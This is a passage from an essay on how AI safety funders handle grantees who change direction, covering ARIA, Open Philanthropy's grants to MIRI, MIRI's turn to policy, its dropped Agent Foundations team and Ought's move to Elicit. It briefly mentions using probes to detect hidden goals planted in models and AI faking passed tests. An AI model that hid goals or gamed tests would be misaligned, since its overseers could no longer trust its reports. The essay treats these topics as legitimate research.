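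The money went to a wider set of tools. Davidad had meant them for checking AI that controls physical systems, such as power grids, but now wanted them to cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents as well. His leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works, to protect infrastructure whose connections have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. He also expected AI companies to train models on such tasks, because a proof has to hold in every case, which makes it harder to fake than a passed test.

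ARIA later cancelled a second competition, for projects that would have used the tools in physical systems. According to Ammann's programme page, the plan was based on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considered false. ARIA considered extending a few existing projects that had made exceptional progress.

ARIA kept its existing contracts but dropped its plans for a second competition on physical systems. A team like HASH's, which had modelled pharmaceutical supply chains, could finish its agreed work but could not compete for a further round. A researcher who joins a programme like this should probably count only on the phase she has signed for, even if the published plan runs for several years.

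### Open Philanthropy funds research it doubts

The longest public record of a funder and a grantee that kept changing direction is that of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI was then working mainly on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how a highly reliable AI should reason, including about itself.

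Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, then recruited four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers to assess them. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. With one exception, the reviewers found the work competent but unimpressive. The advisers compared the combined results to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for making AI safer.

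MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time to discuss the work at length. If so, the reviews were weak evidence about the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy had some sympathy with this view, noting that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI.

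Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It thought its own assessment might be wrong, wanted more variety in a very small field, and credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the alignment problem. Part of the money was a thank-you for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. These are mostly reasons to back an organisation, but MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the grant was for studying the questions in two written agendas, one on agent foundations and a newer one on machine learning.

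Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after one year but to review it more closely after two. By then it would probably want a clearer case that the research mattered, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. It increased its support much sooner than that.

| Award | Amount | Main reason Open Philanthropy published |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Its doubts about the research might be wrong |
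| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | An outstanding machine-learning researcher praised one of MIRI's results |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Pros and cons much as before; a committee set the amount |
| April 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Pros and cons much as before; a committee set the amount |

The four awards come to about $14.6 million. The result that won over the reviewer was logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* adds that Open Philanthropy worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had made other grants in the field. But Open Philanthropy had doubted both the quality and the usefulness of MIRI's mathematics, and its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical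 about the usefulness.

MIRI was also changing its research that year. It had begun looking for new ways to build AI that would be easier to align than systems trained with today's methods, and this became its main focus until 2020. Open Philanthropy didn't mention the new work in its published reasons for the 2017 grant. It justified the largest part of the increase by praising logical induction, which belonged to the agenda MIRI was moving away from. Because the grant was for general support, MIRI could spend it on either agenda.

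In an online discussion of the 2017 grant, one critic proposed what amounts to an agenda-based alternative. Open Philanthropy would publish the questions it wanted answered, ask a panel of experts to choose among the applicants, and renew the money only if the recipients met agreed milestones. It could also hedge by funding two groups. A defender replied that nobody had yet stated the field's questions precisely enough for this, and that existing teams would simply describe their current work in the funder's terms. The critic answered that a young field still needs some standards, because without them a funder will end up paying its friends.

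The later awards did little to settle the argument. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* contains no assessment of the research begun in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's explanation of the 2020 award was just as brief. The committee may have known more than it published. MIRI kept most of this research confidential, so other donors had little evidence besides MIRI's reputation and Open Philanthropy's example.

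Even so, Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's budget grew. In 2017 it aimed to cover about half. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 award and the rest of the previous one would cover roughly 60% of its predicted spending over two years. About $1.46 million of the new award came from Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had started giving through Open Philanthropy.

### MIRI admits failure and turns to policy

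In December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, its executive director Nate Soares conceded that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed." He explained in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the theory was wrong or the problem was too hard. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others turned to new experiments.

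Open Philanthropy accepted MIRI's change of direction by default, because it had already awarded the money for 2021 and a general support grant doesn't oblige the grantee to stick to one line of research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had just awarded MIRI another $563,000 for research. MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser and promised to make its case to donors once it had firmer plans.

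Open Philanthropy's grant pages link to no later award to MIRI. Open Philanthropy may have declined to renew, but MIRI (2024) reports that MIRI hadn't needed to raise more money for some time, having received major support in 2020 and 2021 and scaled back its research. MIRI still expected to have $16 million at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years.

By then MIRI had shifted its spending towards policy and public communication. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that its priorities had changed in 2023 because it had concluded that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, while politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. At least one person at MIRI disagreed and thought that research, including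 work to support safety standards, remained its greater advantage over other organisations.

Past donors had helped build MIRI's reserves, so money from people who thought they were funding mathematics probably paid for some of the new policy work. MIRI acknowledged that it didn't know how many of its earlier research funders would support the new strategy.

MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years at the end of 2025, with a target of $6 million. It told potential donors that it had moved from technical research to raising the alarm (MIRI, 2025). According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, 62% of it from returning donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

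The new money totals $16.3 million, more than all four Open Philanthropy awards. Moskovitz's foundation has long worked closely with Open Philanthropy, so his gift is the best evidence that someone connected with the earlier grants was content with the change. But MIRI credits the donation to Moskovitz personally, so it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's staff agreed. We also can't tell how many of MIRI's other research donors stopped giving, because the fundraiser's figures include only those who came back.

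### The researchers whose agenda MIRI dropped

MIRI was free to change direction, but when it did, some of its researchers could not continue their work there. In June 2024 it announced that it would part with its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant (MIRI, 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time.

MIRI's leaders first considered compromising by asking the team to work on something else, or by letting it become an independent group whose money MIRI would hold and administer separately. They eventually decided that parting was best. Of these cases, this comes closest to a renegotiation, though it was between an organisation and its own staff.

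The delay disrupted the researchers' work. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and that job searches and grant applications then took more. He had been out of work for a little over a month and had no new grant. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, so he planned to do that and asked readers for monthly donations.

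Demski studies when an AI that can alter itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe. This was once one of the main subjects of MIRI's programme, but on his Manifund funding page, *Understanding Trust*, he said he knew of nobody else still working on it, apart from students he planned to take on in 2025. He was still working on it at the end of that year, and in *Understanding Trust Project Update* he said that most of his hope for its future came from a theory by Sam Eisenstat, who had also worked at MIRI.

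Others tried to find the team a new place to work. In the discussion under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, one supporter recalled drafting an open letter against MIRI's decision, then deciding after talking to the researchers that they would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and choose their subjects without depending on leaders who had lost hope in the work. But the team hadn't agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received relatively little. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* also lists AFFINE, but the researchers still seemed likely to have to apply for money separately.

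A donor who had backed MIRI because of this team would have done better to fund the researchers directly. A general support grant leaves an organisation free to change direction, and even to end the work that attracted the donor. The agenda survived mainly because Demski was willing to continue without a salary from MIRI, which many researchers couldn't afford to do.

### Ought and Elicit

Ought, a nonprofit, also had general support from Open Philanthropy. It studied factored cognition, which means breaking a hard question into small ones that different people or AI systems can answer separately. If this worked, people might be able to check each step of an AI's reasoning even when they couldn't judge the whole answer. Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)* reproduces Open Philanthropy's explanation of a $1,593,333 award. The committee that decided MIRI's funding also set the amount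 of this award, which followed one in November 2019.

Ought then moved towards Elicit, an AI assistant that helps people find and summarise research papers. Some of this work could have fairly tested the original idea. For instance, reviewing the literature on a medical treatment involves many small questions about each study, and a product with real users can show whether answering them separately gives better results. But a product also has to attract customers, who may care more about speed than about being able to check each step.

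The 2020 explanation describes only the research, so it can't show what Open Philanthropy thought of Ought's change of direction. To judge that change, a funder would want to know whether Ought had compared Elicit's answers with those of a model that answered the whole question at once, and whether Elicit kept the step-by-step approach if the simpler method worked as well. If Elicit dropped the approach because of such a comparison, the funder would at least have learned something about factored cognition.

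### When an individual grantee changes course

Small grants are less well documented. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Logan Smith to build language-model tools and later reported his work on sparse autoencoders as the grant's result, so it evidently accepted the change. If the autoencoder work had gone badly, the fund would have had less reason to mention it.

Researchers also leave for AI companies. A MIRI researcher who left for one kept a formal tie to MIRI as a research associate, according to a footnote in *Why I'm joining Anthropic*. Because MIRI had employed this researcher, it kept its money and could hire someone else. When an independent grantee takes a job at an AI company halfway through a grant, the funder has to decide whether to ask for the unspent money back, and neither side has much reason to publicise the decision.

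Some people leave alignment altogether. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes rmoehn's four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher and what went wrong. He doesn't blame anyone else, and he urges others to stay in the field. He lists funding as the main requirement for independent research. An account like this can help the next applicant, and funders could easily ask for one whenever a grantee stops.

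Funders have occasionally reviewed a whole group of past grants. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to a 2015 call for proposals by the Future of Life Institute. About eighteen months after the selected projects began, it reviewed which of them its money had made possible and what they had achieved (Open Philanthropy, 2017). A review like this could easily record how many grantees had changed their plans, and whether they produced more or less than the others.

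In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the organisers promise that the Long-Term Future Fund's successor will provide early, fast funding and tolerate failure. Tolerating failure could mean letting a grantee spend her remaining money on another problem, or only that a failed project won't count against her next application. A researcher deciding whether to attempt something risky would want to know which, because in the second case she would still lose the rest of her income by admitting failure early.

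### Learning or drifting

Any of these changes can look like learning or like drift. The grantee may have discovered that the plan won't work and be saving the funder's money, or she may have followed her interests, or the fashion, away from the work the funder paid for. HHMI lets its investigators change topic, so a change of topic there isn't a departure from what it funded.

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, believing that a more intelligent being would be more moral. By about 2003 he had decided that this was wrong and turned to alignment. MIRI then spent several years building communities concerned with extreme risks, took up agent foundations in 2013 and new technical directions in 2017, and turned to policy in 2023. Bourgon regards the willingness to drop a failed strategy as part of MIRI's identity. Donors who share its goal of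 getting humanity safely through the arrival of superhuman AI can see this history as six attempts at one problem, though those who wanted a finished mathematical theory can see it as leaving the work incomplete.

What a grantee gives up by changing direction is some evidence of her motives. Soares announced the failure of MIRI's main project before he had anything to replace it, and MIRI then didn't ask the public for money. An organisation chasing donations would have had good reason to wait until it had a new plan. But MIRI already had another year of Open Philanthropy's money, so it risked less by being honest than a researcher whose grant was about to end would have.

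It also helps if outsiders can check the reason for a change of direction. Davidad's reason rested partly on METR's tests, which people outside ARIA can examine, and ARIA has kept the programme's original plan online beside the new one. Soares gave three possible reasons for MIRI's failure and couldn't choose between them. MIRI kept most of the research confidential, so outsiders can't choose either, and another team could repeat the same mistake without knowing it. Demski came to think that secrecy had also slowed the research, because researchers who don't publish get less feedback.

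The hypothetical interpretability researcher could give her funder better evidence than MIRI did. Before starting, she could write down that she will abandon probes if they miss more than half of the hidden goals planted in unfamiliar wording. If they miss 70% at month fifteen and she stops, the funder can see that she is following her own rule. If they miss only 20% and she still wants to stop, she may have found some other fault, but she would owe the funder a fuller explanation.

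The funder could also pay another laboratory to repeat her main test. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to have found a real fault or to have merely lost interest. If the fault is real, the second laboratory has an 80% chance of finding it. If it isn't, the laboratory still has a 30% chance of reporting one, perhaps because it sets up the probes badly. A repeat that reports a fault would raise the funder's confidence in her from 50% to about 73%, and one that doesn't would lower it to about 22%. These figures are invented, but a repeat could be well worth a few weeks of someone's time before the funder decides what to do with $175,000.

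Such a test works for probes because another laboratory can run them. If only a few people understand a theory, or the researchers keep their work secret, the funder would need to arrange access in advance. It could ask the grantee to name an outside expert who is allowed to read the unpublished work and doesn't depend on its success. If the lead later announces that the approach has failed, the expert could tell the funder whether the idea was wrong or the team pursued it badly.
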